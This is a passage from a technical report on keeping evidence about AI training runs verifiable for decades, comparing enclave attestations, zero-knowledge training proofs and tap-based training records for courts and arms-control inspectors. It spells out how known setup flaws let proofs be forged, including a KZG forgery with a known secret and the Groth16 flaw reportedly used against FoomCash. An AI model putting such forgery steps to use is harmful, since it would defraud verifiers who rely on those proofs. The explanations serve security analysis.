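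### When the manufacturer closes its verification service

Intel's older SGX service shows why saving the quote is not enough. Intel designed the scheme for home computers and to hide which machine had signed a report. Each processor belonged to a group, and anyone with the group's public key could check a signature without learning which processor had made it. But Intel did not publish those keys, as Knauth and colleagues explain, so verifiers had to send their quotes to Intel's web service, which returned a signed verdict.

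Intel announced the closure and restricted access to the test version in September 2024. On 2 April 2025 it shut down every version of the service, less than ten years after the first SGX processors. Intel explained that many products that used the service were no longer supported, and that newer ones worked only with the replacement service.

Since the shutdown, a developer who kept only an SGX quote from 2020 can no longer have it checked unless Intel still holds the group keys and agrees to help, even if the quote is genuine and no key has leaked. If the developer also kept Intel's signed verification result, third parties can verify that result, which includes the original quote, as Knauth and colleagues point out. The result also includes the time Intel produced it, so the developer has a date from outside its own machine.

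The replacement is better suited to archives because it uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures, and a verifier can download the certificates in advance and check quotes without contacting Intel. Intel said data-centre customers had moved to it because they wanted more control and less dependence on Intel's infrastructure.

But parts of the new system are already changing. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, by the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, gave 30 April 2026 as the end date for two older versions of the certificate service. Intel also expects to stop updating its Windows attestation software by the end of 2026, while the Linux version continues. Neither change harms a developer that has saved the certificates and a working verifier, but one that waits until a lawsuit to download them may find them gone.

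### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge, already includes much of this archive. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and attests that the smaller version came from the original. The auditor and the developer then load the encrypted tests and the encrypted model into another enclave, which runs the tests and publishes a report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Finally, users of the model receive a report showing that they are using the version that got the score.

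The reports go into a public transparency log together with the enclave's software and build scripts, so anyone can rebuild the test environment. The authors suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use them in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. An independently kept log could also help date the reports.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of processor cores without an enclave. On an ordinary GPU it cost only $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost is for the unprotected processor. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Speed fell from 202 tokens a second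 on the GPU to 1.84.

Most of that gap exists because the prototype had no protected GPU. According to the paper, adding one could bring the overhead down to as little as five times. That is still much more than NVIDIA's 2%, so the claim that enclaves add little overhead depends on GPUs with built-in protection and software that uses them well.

*Attestable Audits* covers the attestation of evaluations, not training. A court could not learn from a 2027 test score how many operations the training run used or whether an author's books were in the dataset.

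However, one of its suggestions would be valuable for any old evidence. The parties can run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers and decide later which report to trust. If one manufacturer's key leaks in 2032, the other reports are unaffected. But a single broken enclave can expose the model or the test data. The parties can afford to repeat an audit on different hardware, but repeating a training run would double its cost.

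### Keys that limit a leak

A timestamp protects old reports externally. The machine could also protect them by regularly changing its signing key, as in the designs that Gurevin and colleagues compare.

With forward-secure signatures, the machine derives each period's key from the previous one, then deletes the previous one. The derivation can't be reversed, so a thief who steals the key in 2032 can sign for 2032 and later but not for 2027. A report from 2027 would remain trustworthy after that leak even without a timestamp, as long as the machine had really deleted its old keys. Key-insulated signatures also protect later periods, because a separate device has to contribute to each new key.

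Gurevin and colleagues go further with a signature that is safe even if an attacker sees every signing key after use. A separate chip generates a set of small keys for each signature. The processor reads only the keys it needs for a given report and nonce, and the memory erases the rest. An attacker who copies the keys the processor read can't use them to sign anything else. Signing took 3.4 milliseconds, against 23.1 for the standard elliptic-curve method. Verification took 127.3 milliseconds, but that delay hardly matters for a report that a court may check once.

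These designs would make an ordinary leak much less damaging, but they don't solve the problem of a dishonest owner. Gurevin and colleagues assume that the attacker works through software and can't open the processor or reach the separate chip. A developer owns its machines and could try both. Forward-secure keys don't protect against a developer that stole a key in 2026, because the developer could derive the 2027 key from the stolen one.

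Changing keys also fails if all of them come from one permanent secret. AMD derives a new signing key for each firmware version from a secret seed in the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports a way to extract that seed with software alone.

### Post-quantum signatures

A quantum computer that could break elliptic-curve signatures would affect every machine that uses them, no matter how well its owner had guarded the key. The one-time signatures of Gurevin and colleagues would also fail because they depend on related mathematics.

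By late 2026, none of the main manufacturers appeared to offer attestation reports with post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand a quantum computer. Intel (2026) had introduced quantum-resistant memory encryption and checks on the processor's internal code, and was close to finishing the same change for firmware. It said its work on the new signature standards was still in progress and promised protection across all new platforms by 2030. AMD's latest server processor has post-quantum cryptography in its root of trust, the part of the chip on which its other security depends, according to Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, but that does not establish that its attestation reports carry post-quantum signatures. NVIDIA did not appear to offer such reports for its GPUs either.

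A developer that trains in 2027 will probably get reports with elliptic-curve signatures, and will have to timestamp the whole archive before anyone can break those signatures. Post-quantum signatures would give the developer more time to do this. They would not protect against a stolen attestation key, because the thief could use the key to sign false reports with valid post-quantum signatures.

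## The case for proofs that need no signing key or trusted setup

A training proof has no attestation key that someone could steal. The checker runs a public program on the proof and the developer's commitments. Anyone who runs the same program on them in 2058 will get the same answer, without a manufacturer having to keep a verification service open for thirty years.

The best argument for proofs is that they protect against a dishonest hardware owner, which early timestamps and key changes can't do for attestations. If a training proof is sound, a developer who owns every machine, opens every chip and reads every byte of memory still can't prove a false statement about the run.

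A proof that needs no signing key can still be forged if someone holds another secret that allows it. Many proof systems begin with a trusted setup, and anyone who keeps the setup's secret can forge proofs. Many also rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a quantum computer could break. Hash-based proofs avoid both problems. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families. The proofs it calls zk-SNARKs are small (around 128 bytes) and quick to check, but they use elliptic curves and often need a new setup for every computation. Its zk-STARKs take their parameters from public randomness and rely only on hash functions. The names overlap in practice, so it is safer to check a system's assumptions than to rely on its name.

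### What a setup secret can do

KZG, a commitment scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, is an example of a scheme that relies on a setup secret. The developer turns its data into a polynomial f, for instance by using the numbers in a table as coefficients, and publishes a short commitment to f. Later it can "open" the commitment at a point z by stating the value y = f(z) and proving that this value is correct without revealing the rest of f. Many proof systems reduce a long computation to a few such openings, so anyone who can fake an opening can fake the whole proof.

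The scheme starts from a point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number a gives another point, aG. Anyone can add two such points, or multiply one by a known number, but nobody can recover a from aG with today's computers. Given aG, bG and cG, a checker can use an operation called a pairing to test whether ab = c without learning any of the three numbers.

For the setup, somebody picks a random number s, publishes the points G, sG, s²G and so on up to some maximum power, and destroys s. The developer can now compute the commitment

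C = f(s)G

without knowing s, by multiplying each published point by the matching coefficient and adding the results.

If f(z) really equals y, the polynomial f(X) − y is zero at z, so X − z divides it without a remainder. Call the quotient q(X). The developer sends the point q(s)G as its proof, and the checker uses the pairing to test whether

f(s) − y = q(s) × (s − z).

If y is false, the division leaves a remainder, so no polynomial q exists. But somebody who knows s can forge a proof without q. They subtract the false yG from C, divide the result by the number s − z, and send the resulting point, which passes the test for any y they choose.

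This example uses small numbers, though real ones have about 77 digits. Suppose f(X) = X² + 3 and z = 2, so the true value is 7. The quotient is X + 2. If s is 10, the checker tests whether 103 − 7 = 12 × 8, which is correct. If the developer wants to claim that the value is 23, dividing X² − 20 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of −16, so the honest method fails. But a forger who knows that s is 10 can calculate (103 − 23) ÷ 8 = 10 and send 10G. The checker accepts because 103 − 23 = 10 × 8.

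Anyone who kept the setup secret s could forge proofs from the day of the setup, so no timestamp can show that a proof was made before forgery became possible. Anyone with a quantum computer could later do the same by calculating s from the published point sG, even if every participant had destroyed s.

### Ceremonies and their limits

Developers reduce the risk that someone keeps the secret by splitting the setup among many people in a process called a ceremony. Each participant receives the current points, picks a random number r, multiplies the point for s by r, the point for s² by r², and so on, then passes on the result and deletes r. The new points encode powers of rs. Anyone can use the pairing to check that each participant built on the previous points rather than replacing them with points whose secret they knew.

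After the last participant contributes, the secret is the product of all the participants' random numbers. A conspirator who lacks even one of those numbers can't compute the secret, so one honest participant is enough to protect it.

This suits an agreement between a few states, since each can send a participant and trust its own. It is less convincing to later parties who took no part in the 2026 ceremony, such as a state that joins the agreement in 2035 or a claimant who sues in 2053. The new state could add its own random number when it joins, but this would only change the parameters for future proofs. The proofs from 2027 would still depend on the old secret.

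This objection is weak when the ceremony is very large. The developers of the Ethereum blockchain ran one for a KZG setup between January and August 2023 and collected more than 140,000 contributions. An attacker would need the random number behind every contribution to reconstruct the secret. However, Ethereum's parameters support polynomials with at most 32,768 coefficients, while the longest table in the system of Liang and colleagues has more than eight million entries. Using KZG at that size would require splitting the tables or relying on a different ceremony.

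### Setups that failed without a kept secret

Setup ceremonies protect only against participants who keep their random numbers, and the best-known failure came from a flaw in the setup procedure itself. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts people pay, launched in 2016 with parameters from a ceremony with six participants. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that the procedure produced some extra values that should never have become public. Anyone could have used them to make false proofs and create coins from nothing, even if all six participants had been honest.

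The company kept the discovery secret, replaced the proof system in October 2018 and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but counterfeiting is difficult to rule out because the amounts are hidden. The procedure came from an academic paper that specialists had been reading for years.

A training proof made with this system would have had a break date of 2016, when the extra values became public, although nobody is known to have noticed the problem until 2018.

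A setup can also fail through carelessness. In early 2026, attackers reportedly took around $2 million from FoomCash, a blockchain lottery that used Groth16, a popular proof system with very short proofs. Its operators had skipped the last step of the setup. A Groth16 checker tests an equation of the form

AB = αβ + Lγ + Cδ,

where A, B and C come from the proof, L depends on the statement, and the Greek letters come from the setup (the checker sees all of these only as curve points). Without the last step, γ and δ were equal. An attacker could copy α and β from the public parameters, use them as A and B, and set C to −L. The last two terms then cancel, and the equation holds whatever the statement says.

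An expert could have found this mistake by reading the parameters, but could not tell from them whether somebody had kept the setup's secret. A developer that uses a trusted setup for training evidence should therefore archive the parameters and the full record of the ceremony, and have an outsider examine both in 2027.

### How hash-based proofs work

A hash-based proof uses no elliptic-curve points. The prover writes out the computation as a long table and treats the entries as values of a polynomial. It then evaluates that polynomial at many more points than the table has entries and commits to these values with a tree of hashes. The checker asks for the values at a few random points and tests whether they obey the rules of the computation.

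The extra points make a few samples sufficient. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so changing one entry in the table changes most of the extended version. A checker who samples a few random points is therefore likely to catch even a single altered number. A separate test confirms that the committed values do come from a polynomial of low degree. Many proofs that use elliptic curves rely on the same principle. In the system of Liang and colleagues, two different tables with eight million entries have less than a 1 in 2<sup>250</sup> chance of matching at a random point.

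These proofs use only public parameters, so there is no setup secret to protect. They also rely on hash functions, which quantum computers threaten much less than elliptic curves. Their main disadvantage is that they take up hundreds of kilobytes instead of hundreds of bytes. That matters on a blockchain, where every byte costs money, but hardly matters for an archived file.

So far, researchers have used hash-based proofs on fairly small machine learning problems. Repetto and colleagues used RISC Zero, a hash-based system, with k-means clustering and support vector machines, which are both far simpler than a neural network.

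### What researchers have proved so far

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) surveyed proof systems in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and listed five properties they consider critical for checking AI, including a setup without secrets and resistance to quantum computers. They found that most research concerns the use of finished models and much less concerns training.

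Comparisons of training proofs concentrate on speed and scale. The tables by Liang and colleagues and by Peigné and colleagues have no column for trusted setup or vulnerability to quantum attacks. This omission is serious for anyone choosing a system for long-lived evidence, because two proofs that are equally fast today may remain trustworthy for very different lengths of time. In many of these systems, how long a proof lasts depends mostly on the commitment scheme.

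| System | Proof family | Setup and quantum exposure | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Protocol for logistic regression | Not in either comparison | About 1,000 parameters | 600 s to prove, after 3,690 s to commit |
| zkDL, 2023 | Circuit that flattens the network | Not in either comparison | 10 million parameters | Under 1 s per update |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Layer-by-layer proofs, chained by recursion | Not in either comparison | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per iteration |
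| VeriLoRA, 2026 | Finite-field proof of fine-tuning | Not in either comparison | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | About 250 s per step |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Layer-by-layer proofs with elliptic-curve commitments | No secret if the curve points come from a public procedure; a quantum computer breaks it | 13 billion parameters, evaluation only | 131 s for the operations covered |

The systems' performance is hard to compare because they prove different things. *zkDL* (2023) proves single updates of an eight-layer network. Peng and colleagues attribute its speed partly to handling layers and training iterations in parallel. Kaizen, the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, also combines each iteration's proof with the earlier ones. Each new proof shows that the current iteration is correct and that a valid proof existed for the previous one, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based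 Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). This keeps the final proof the same size however long the training lasts.

VeriLoRA comes closest to current practice. It covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. At 250 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on a single GPU, which a developer could afford. But Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of full training by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

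All these systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one GPUs perform. Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas GPUs round after every operation, so their results depend on the order of operations. The prover therefore has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers first. The difference hardly affects a test score, but over a long training run small differences accumulate, and the weights in the proof may no longer match the weights the developer released.

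Liang and colleagues estimate that a trainer could cheat zkLLMPoT with a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>127</sup>. Nearly all of this risk comes from the commitment scheme, since the algebraic checks contribute less than 1 in 2<sup>209</sup>. The commitments bind the trainer only while nobody can compute a from aG. A quantum computer that could do this would let a trainer open one commitment to two different sets of weights, which would make proofs easy to forge. It would not reveal the hidden weights, because the scheme's secrecy holds against unlimited computing power. For evidence, however, it matters more that proofs stay hard to forge than that the weights stay secret.

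The scheme needs a list of curve points whose mathematical relations to each other nobody knows. A developer free to choose the points could pick ones whose relations it knew and cheat from the start. The usual remedy is to derive the points by hashing a public text, so that anyone can repeat the derivation.

### A design for proving a large run

Peigné and colleagues propose reducing the cost by proving only a random sample of the run. Their example is a model like Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million.

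Before training, the developer publishes a hash of its training procedure, dataset and starting weights, but keeps the procedure private. The auditor also picks a random number, called the audit seed, and publishes a commitment to it.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results for every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so that it can't change an early one without changing all the later ones. The auditor attaches a device that hashes the traffic on the network cables between the machines. Without this independent record, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

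When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the audit seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the weights and reruns the step on its GPUs. It passes the results to a small checking program inside a zkVM, a proof system that can prove an ordinary program ran correctly. The program compares the results with the published hashes and recalculates a random selection of the results, with the same rounding as the GPU.

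The zkVM never has to repeat the training step, which Peigné and colleagues estimate reduces the work around a hundred-thousandfold. Proving one full step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost roughly $14,000. The system then merges the separate proofs into a single hash-based proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

For a compute limit, each proof also carries a running total of operations. It adds the current step's operations to the previous total and shows that the result is below the declared maximum, which would be 10<sup>26</sup> in the running example.

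### What the samples would catch

Matrix multiplication takes the most computation to check. For exact numbers, Freivalds' algorithm tests whether C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. With GPU rounding, the two sides differ slightly even when C is correct, so the test would reject honest developers. Peigné and colleagues therefore sample individual entries of the result and recalculate each one.

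They choose 4,605 random entries per matrix and state that if at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the check misses the errors with a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>. This is correct, because when 1% are wrong, a random entry is right with probability 0.99, and all 4,605 are right with probability 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup>.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as errors become rarer. If 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the same sample misses them about 1% of the time. It misses a single wrong entry in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers more than 99.9% of the time. An ordinary hash-based proof would catch that entry because its extra points spread every error over most of the table, but errors in the sampled matrices are not spread this way.

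The 10<sup>−20</sup> figure also applies only to a matrix that the auditor checks. For the whole run, the main risk is that the auditor checks the wrong steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Peigné and colleagues give the same figure and describe their method as "detection-grade". That would be enough to deter most large frauds, but it is far below the usual standard in cryptography.

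Small frauds are much easier to hide. Suppose a developer trains on copyrighted books missing from its committed dataset in just ten of a run's 100,000 steps. An auditor who checks 1,000 steps will miss all ten about 90% of the time, so such a proof would be of little use to the author who sues in 2045.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their suggested mix of checks would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. That mix contains only ten proofs of full steps, alongside thousands of checks on single operations or layers. A heavier audit of 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost an estimated $7 million to $14 million in the general case.

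Compute limits are much cheaper to check, because a large excess is hard to hide in a few training steps. If a developer secretly trains on ten times the declared data, nine out of ten steps use data that the dataset's hash doesn't cover, and two random checks will find this 99% of the time. If the developer trains on twice the declared data, seven checks are enough. The network device would reveal extra steps by counting the exchanges between machines. Peigné and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

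The basic design does not show that the committed starting weights were random rather than taken from an undeclared run, which leaves a large gap in a compute claim. Peigné and colleagues list a proof of the starting weights' origin as a later upgrade, which is not ready for use.

### How far the design is from a working system

Nobody has built this system. Peigné and colleagues measured how much training a 7-billion-parameter model slows down when GPUs have to give exactly repeatable results. They only estimated the overhead of the proofs, using an assumed speed that they say may be optimistic.

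The biggest uncertainty is about proving backpropagation, the part of each training step that works out how to change the weights. Kaizen and zkDL can prove it in fixed-point arithmetic. Nobody has proved it with the rounding that GPUs use for a language model, even one with only a million parameters. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list, and say that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

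The design also covers only dense models, which use every parameter to process every word. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Developers of the most capable models increasingly rely on all three, so the current design would leave out much of what an agreement would need to cover.

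Hardware faults are another problem. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and a run of this size would probably contain 100 to 1,000 such events. If each one spoils a single step in a run of 100,000, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps should expect to find one to ten of them. Because even an honest developer would then fail part of its audit, a dishonest one could blame its failures on the hardware. The auditor would need rules for telling honest developers from dishonest ones, which Peigné and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

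### The keys that remain

A proof that needs no secret key may still be part of a procedure that needs one. In this design, the auditor signs the end of the chain with an ordinary signing key. If that key leaks in 2032, a forger could sign a different chain for a run from 2027. The developer can guard against this by having the signed chain timestamped in 2027, as it would for an enclave attestation.

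The network device is more worrying. It uses a secret key to compute its hashes, and Peigné and colleagues assume that the developer has not tampered with the device or conspired with whoever runs it. A developer that took control of the device in 2026 could supply false traffic for the 2027 run, much like the developer that extracts its own attestation key. A cheaper version of the design replaces the auditor's device with a network card that signs its own reports, which brings back the attestation key that proofs were supposed to avoid.

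The developer would still have a harder job than someone with a stolen attestation key, who only has to sign a false number. The developer would also have to produce training steps that pass the sampled checks and lead to the weights it released. This advantage depends on closing the gap around the starting weights.

The last stage of the proof can also undo the benefit of using hashes. Developers sometimes shrink a hash-based proof by "wrapping" it in a Groth16 proof, an option Peigné and colleagues mention. The wrapped version depends on elliptic curves and a trusted setup. A developer that needs the smaller version for another purpose should also archive the original hash-based proof.

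### Why a court may doubt what convinced the auditor

In an interactive proof, the auditor asks random questions and the developer answers them. As with a nonce, only the auditor can be sure when she chose the questions. A court that reads the transcript years later therefore can't be sure that the developer committed to its answers before she chose them.

Suppose the auditor secretly told the developer in advance which 4,605 entries she would ask about. The developer could calculate those correctly and fill the rest of the matrix with invented numbers, and the written record would look exactly like that of an honest audit. The developer could even invent the auditor and write both sides of the conversation.

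A timestamp on the transcript doesn't solve this problem. Anyone who chooses the questions can forge a transcript on the day of the audit, so the break date is never later than the timestamp.

Some interactive systems leave no proof that a court could check later. Liang and colleagues mention one, Confidential-DPproof, which shows an auditor that a developer followed certain privacy rules during training. The auditor has to stay online throughout, which took about 100 hours in the published test. Liang and colleagues' own system does produce a lasting proof, which they call transferable because other people can check it with little computation. Those people can confirm the model's score on the auditor's test sequences, but not that the auditor chose the sequences after the developer had fixed the model's weights.

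Interactive proofs can have the most durable kind of soundness. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive proof for calculations with rounded numbers that holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The work is theoretical and concerns general computations, not training. An inspector who took part in such a proof in 2027 would have no reason to doubt it after quantum computers arrived, but her successor in 2049 would have to rely on her account of it.

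That may be acceptable in a liability case, because the court can question the auditor as a witness. But in a dispute between rival states, an inspector may convince only her own government.

The usual way to make a proof transferable is to remove the auditor's choice of questions. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the developer calculates each question by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't choose convenient questions because it can't control the hash function's output. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that the resulting proof is self-contained, so anyone can check it without further interaction.

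A dishonest developer can, however, keep changing some unimportant number in its commitments and recalculating the hash until the new questions are easier. This is hopeless against a proof that accepts a false statement once in 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. But if an audit samples training steps and misses fraud in 1% of steps once in 23,000 attempts, an ordinary computer might succeed in less than a second. Fiat–Shamir therefore works inside the zkVM, where the error is tiny, but it would be a poor way to choose which steps to audit.

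Peigné and colleagues avoid this by using the auditor's hidden seed to choose which steps the developer must prove. They also suggest using public random numbers, which would be much better for a court. If a timestamp shows that the developer's chain was complete before the random number appeared, anyone can recalculate in 2040 which steps the developer had to prove, without trusting the auditor's account of how she chose them.

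Even then, the developer could prepare 23,000 slightly different chains, have each one timestamped privately, wait for the random number and present a chain that passes. To prevent this, the developer would have to register each run in a public log before training and enter only one final chain for it. The log's rules would also have to treat a missing answer as a failed audit. Otherwise, a developer that received awkward questions could claim to have lost the files and ask for new questions.

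## The case for keeping training records and checking them again

A developer that produces an attestation or a training proof in 2027 has to decide at that point which claim it will support. An attestation of the total number of operations, for example, would not help an author who asks in 2045 whether the dataset contained her books. A training record keeps the data itself, so experts can use newer software to check claims that nobody thought of in 2027.

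An inspector can also check training records without trusting the developer's hardware. Suppose she receives hash commitments to the data, the batch order and the checkpoints during training in 2027, and keeps them in her own archive. In 2040 the developer hands over the files, and she hashes them and compares the results with the commitments. If they match and the hash function is still secure, these are the files from 2027. She can then rerun parts of the training on a machine she trusts. She never relies on a signature from the developer's hardware, so an attestation key leak in 2032 would not affect her check.

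To convince a court or a third state that she didn't alter her list later, she would need a timestamp or an identical copy held by the developer.

### A design built on network taps

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a full system of this kind for an agreement between rival states. The paper is a 2026 working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes. It is hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

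The inspecting state installs taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network cables. Each tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. The developer receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap leaks nothing else. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information, so each side records when the hashes arrive. Both sides store the hashes, and the developer also stores the original traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which files.

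Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. The set contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, including one that the developer trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreement's rules. A result leaves the isolated computers only if all the clusters agree, and it may be no more than the list of hashes they checked.

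An inspector can use GPUs she doesn't trust for the heavy computation. A small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised GPU can't just copy it. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. By Cankaya's figures, an inspector who checks 3,000 random samples and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the record is false.

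The developer's confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, so a rival can't collect encrypted copies to read later.

The taps only collect evidence, so inspectors can evaluate it later and recheck old records with better software. A developer that cheats in 2027 therefore has to guess which patterns inspectors will be able to detect in 2040.

However, the design is better suited to monitoring finished models than to monitoring training. By default, the taps copy traffic between a group of servers and the outside world, which includes users' prompts and the model's answers. To monitor training, inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group, or tap the much faster connections that link GPUs to each other and to storage. Cankaya expects that inspectors would be able to copy only random samples of that faster traffic. Engineers are still testing whether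 they can split the light in these cables without disrupting the connection.

### Why the design avoids mutually trusted chips

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to having both states agree on one secure chip to do the recording, mainly because nobody can show that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

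Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to check warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Enclaves would also require both states to trust the vendor. A commercial chipmaker probably can't keep out a determined foreign government, and is even less likely to resist its own. New chips also take years to develop, while the taps are meant to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months.

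In this design, the only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. A basic splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope. Each side relies on its own computers for everything else.

This removes the attestation key as a point of failure, but it makes guards and inspections much more important, because someone could replace a tap in 2027 or run a cable around it. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building and everyone who enters, and doesn't rely on tamper-evident seals or signing keys alone. A developer that got past the guards would still have to feed the taps false traffic that would pass when recomputed in 2040, which is much harder than signing a false total with a stolen key.

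### Shavit's proposal from 2023

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* had already proposed hashing weights during training and rerunning parts of the training afterwards. In that design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The timing is random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights before each hash. The developer keeps a "training transcript" with the data in order, the checkpoints and the hyperparameters (settings such as how strongly each batch changes the weights).

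An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the transcript of the run that produced it. The two sides then rerun selected segments on an isolated cluster they both trust. Cankaya replaces the two parts that both sides must trust, swapping the firmware for taps and the shared cluster for separately trusted ones.

The firmware would be the weaker point for long-lived evidence. It either stores the hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs them with the chip's secret key and sends them to a server. A developer that defeated the firmware or extracted the key could supply false hashes. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could do this, and relies on inspectors to check a random sample of chips for tampering.

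The proposal also identifies a problem that no later design has fully solved. A developer may be willing to spend more on faking a transcript than it spent on the original training, and nobody has proved that any efficient test would catch the fake. But the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the inspectors will run, and the inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. The inspectors' advantage should grow over time, since researchers will keep inventing tests that a developer in 2027 could not have prepared for.

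Shavit wanted inspectors to find violations from the previous few months, and the developer would have to keep its transcripts only until the inspection. Keeping transcripts for 16 or 31 years is a much larger task.

### What an exact replay needs

To repeat a training step, a checker needs the weights from before the step, the same batch of data, the random seeds and the state of the optimiser, which is the part of the training program that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. Even then, an ordinary GPU will usually give a slightly different answer the second time, because it rounds after every addition and does not always add numbers in the same order.

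A calculator that keeps three digits has the same problem. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 0.8 to 100, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Choi and colleagues' tolerant method works for stored checkpoints because the checker can compare two sets of weights directly. She can't do this with hashes, since a difference in a single bit produces a completely different hash.

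The hashes from the taps are the main difficulty, because hardly anyone could afford to store the traffic behind them. Peigné and colleagues put the traffic between machines in a modern training cluster at several hundred gigabytes per second. At 300 gigabytes per second, a month of training produces almost 780 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The developer would instead have to regenerate the challenged traffic bit for bit, but even the way a computer divides data into packets varies between runs. Cankaya says custom networking software can prevent this variation, citing research that was not yet public.

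Developers can force GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs and measured slowdowns of 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of the extra time goes into attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Peigné and colleagues use the same range as their estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model. At those rates, a $100 million run would cost an extra $1.6 million to $8.2 million.

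The true figure could be higher because the test did not split individual layers between the GPUs in a server, as developers of very large models do. With existing software, a fixed order slows communication between those GPUs by at least 64%, which Peigné and colleagues say could add 6 to 10% to each step. They expect that GPUs could do most of this communication while computing and that custom software could remove the rest of the delay, but they have tested neither on a full run.

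### How much storage a whole run takes

Each weight in a model of this size usually takes two bytes, so one snapshot of 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes. Peigné and colleagues have the developer keep a rolling window of snapshots from the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes, and delete the oldest snapshot whenever a new one arrives.

The window works for questions about recent steps, but it is almost useless in 2040. In a two-month run of 100,000 steps, it reaches back less than an hour and a half. By the end of training, the developer has deleted the weights from 99.9% of the steps, so an inspector who picks a step at random in 2040 will almost certainly pick one whose weights are gone.

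Peigné and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest dividing the run into periods. In each period, the auditor would draw her questions and receive the training proofs before the developer deletes the weights. That would leave good evidence about the steps she chose, but nobody could check the other steps later.

Keeping every snapshot would solve the problem, but it would take 81 petabytes of storage. Even then, the steps could not be repeated in full, because the snapshots leave out the optimiser's state. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, which take 3.24 terabytes at four bytes each. Training programs usually also keep a more precise copy of the weights, which takes another 1.62 terabytes. A full checkpoint therefore needs about 4.86 terabytes, six times as much as a snapshot.

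| What the developer keeps from a run of 100,000 steps | Storage |
|---|---|
| Snapshots of the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes |
| Snapshots of all steps | 81 petabytes |
| Full checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 486 terabytes |
| Full checkpoints every 100 steps | 4.86 petabytes |
| Full checkpoints of all steps | 486 petabytes |

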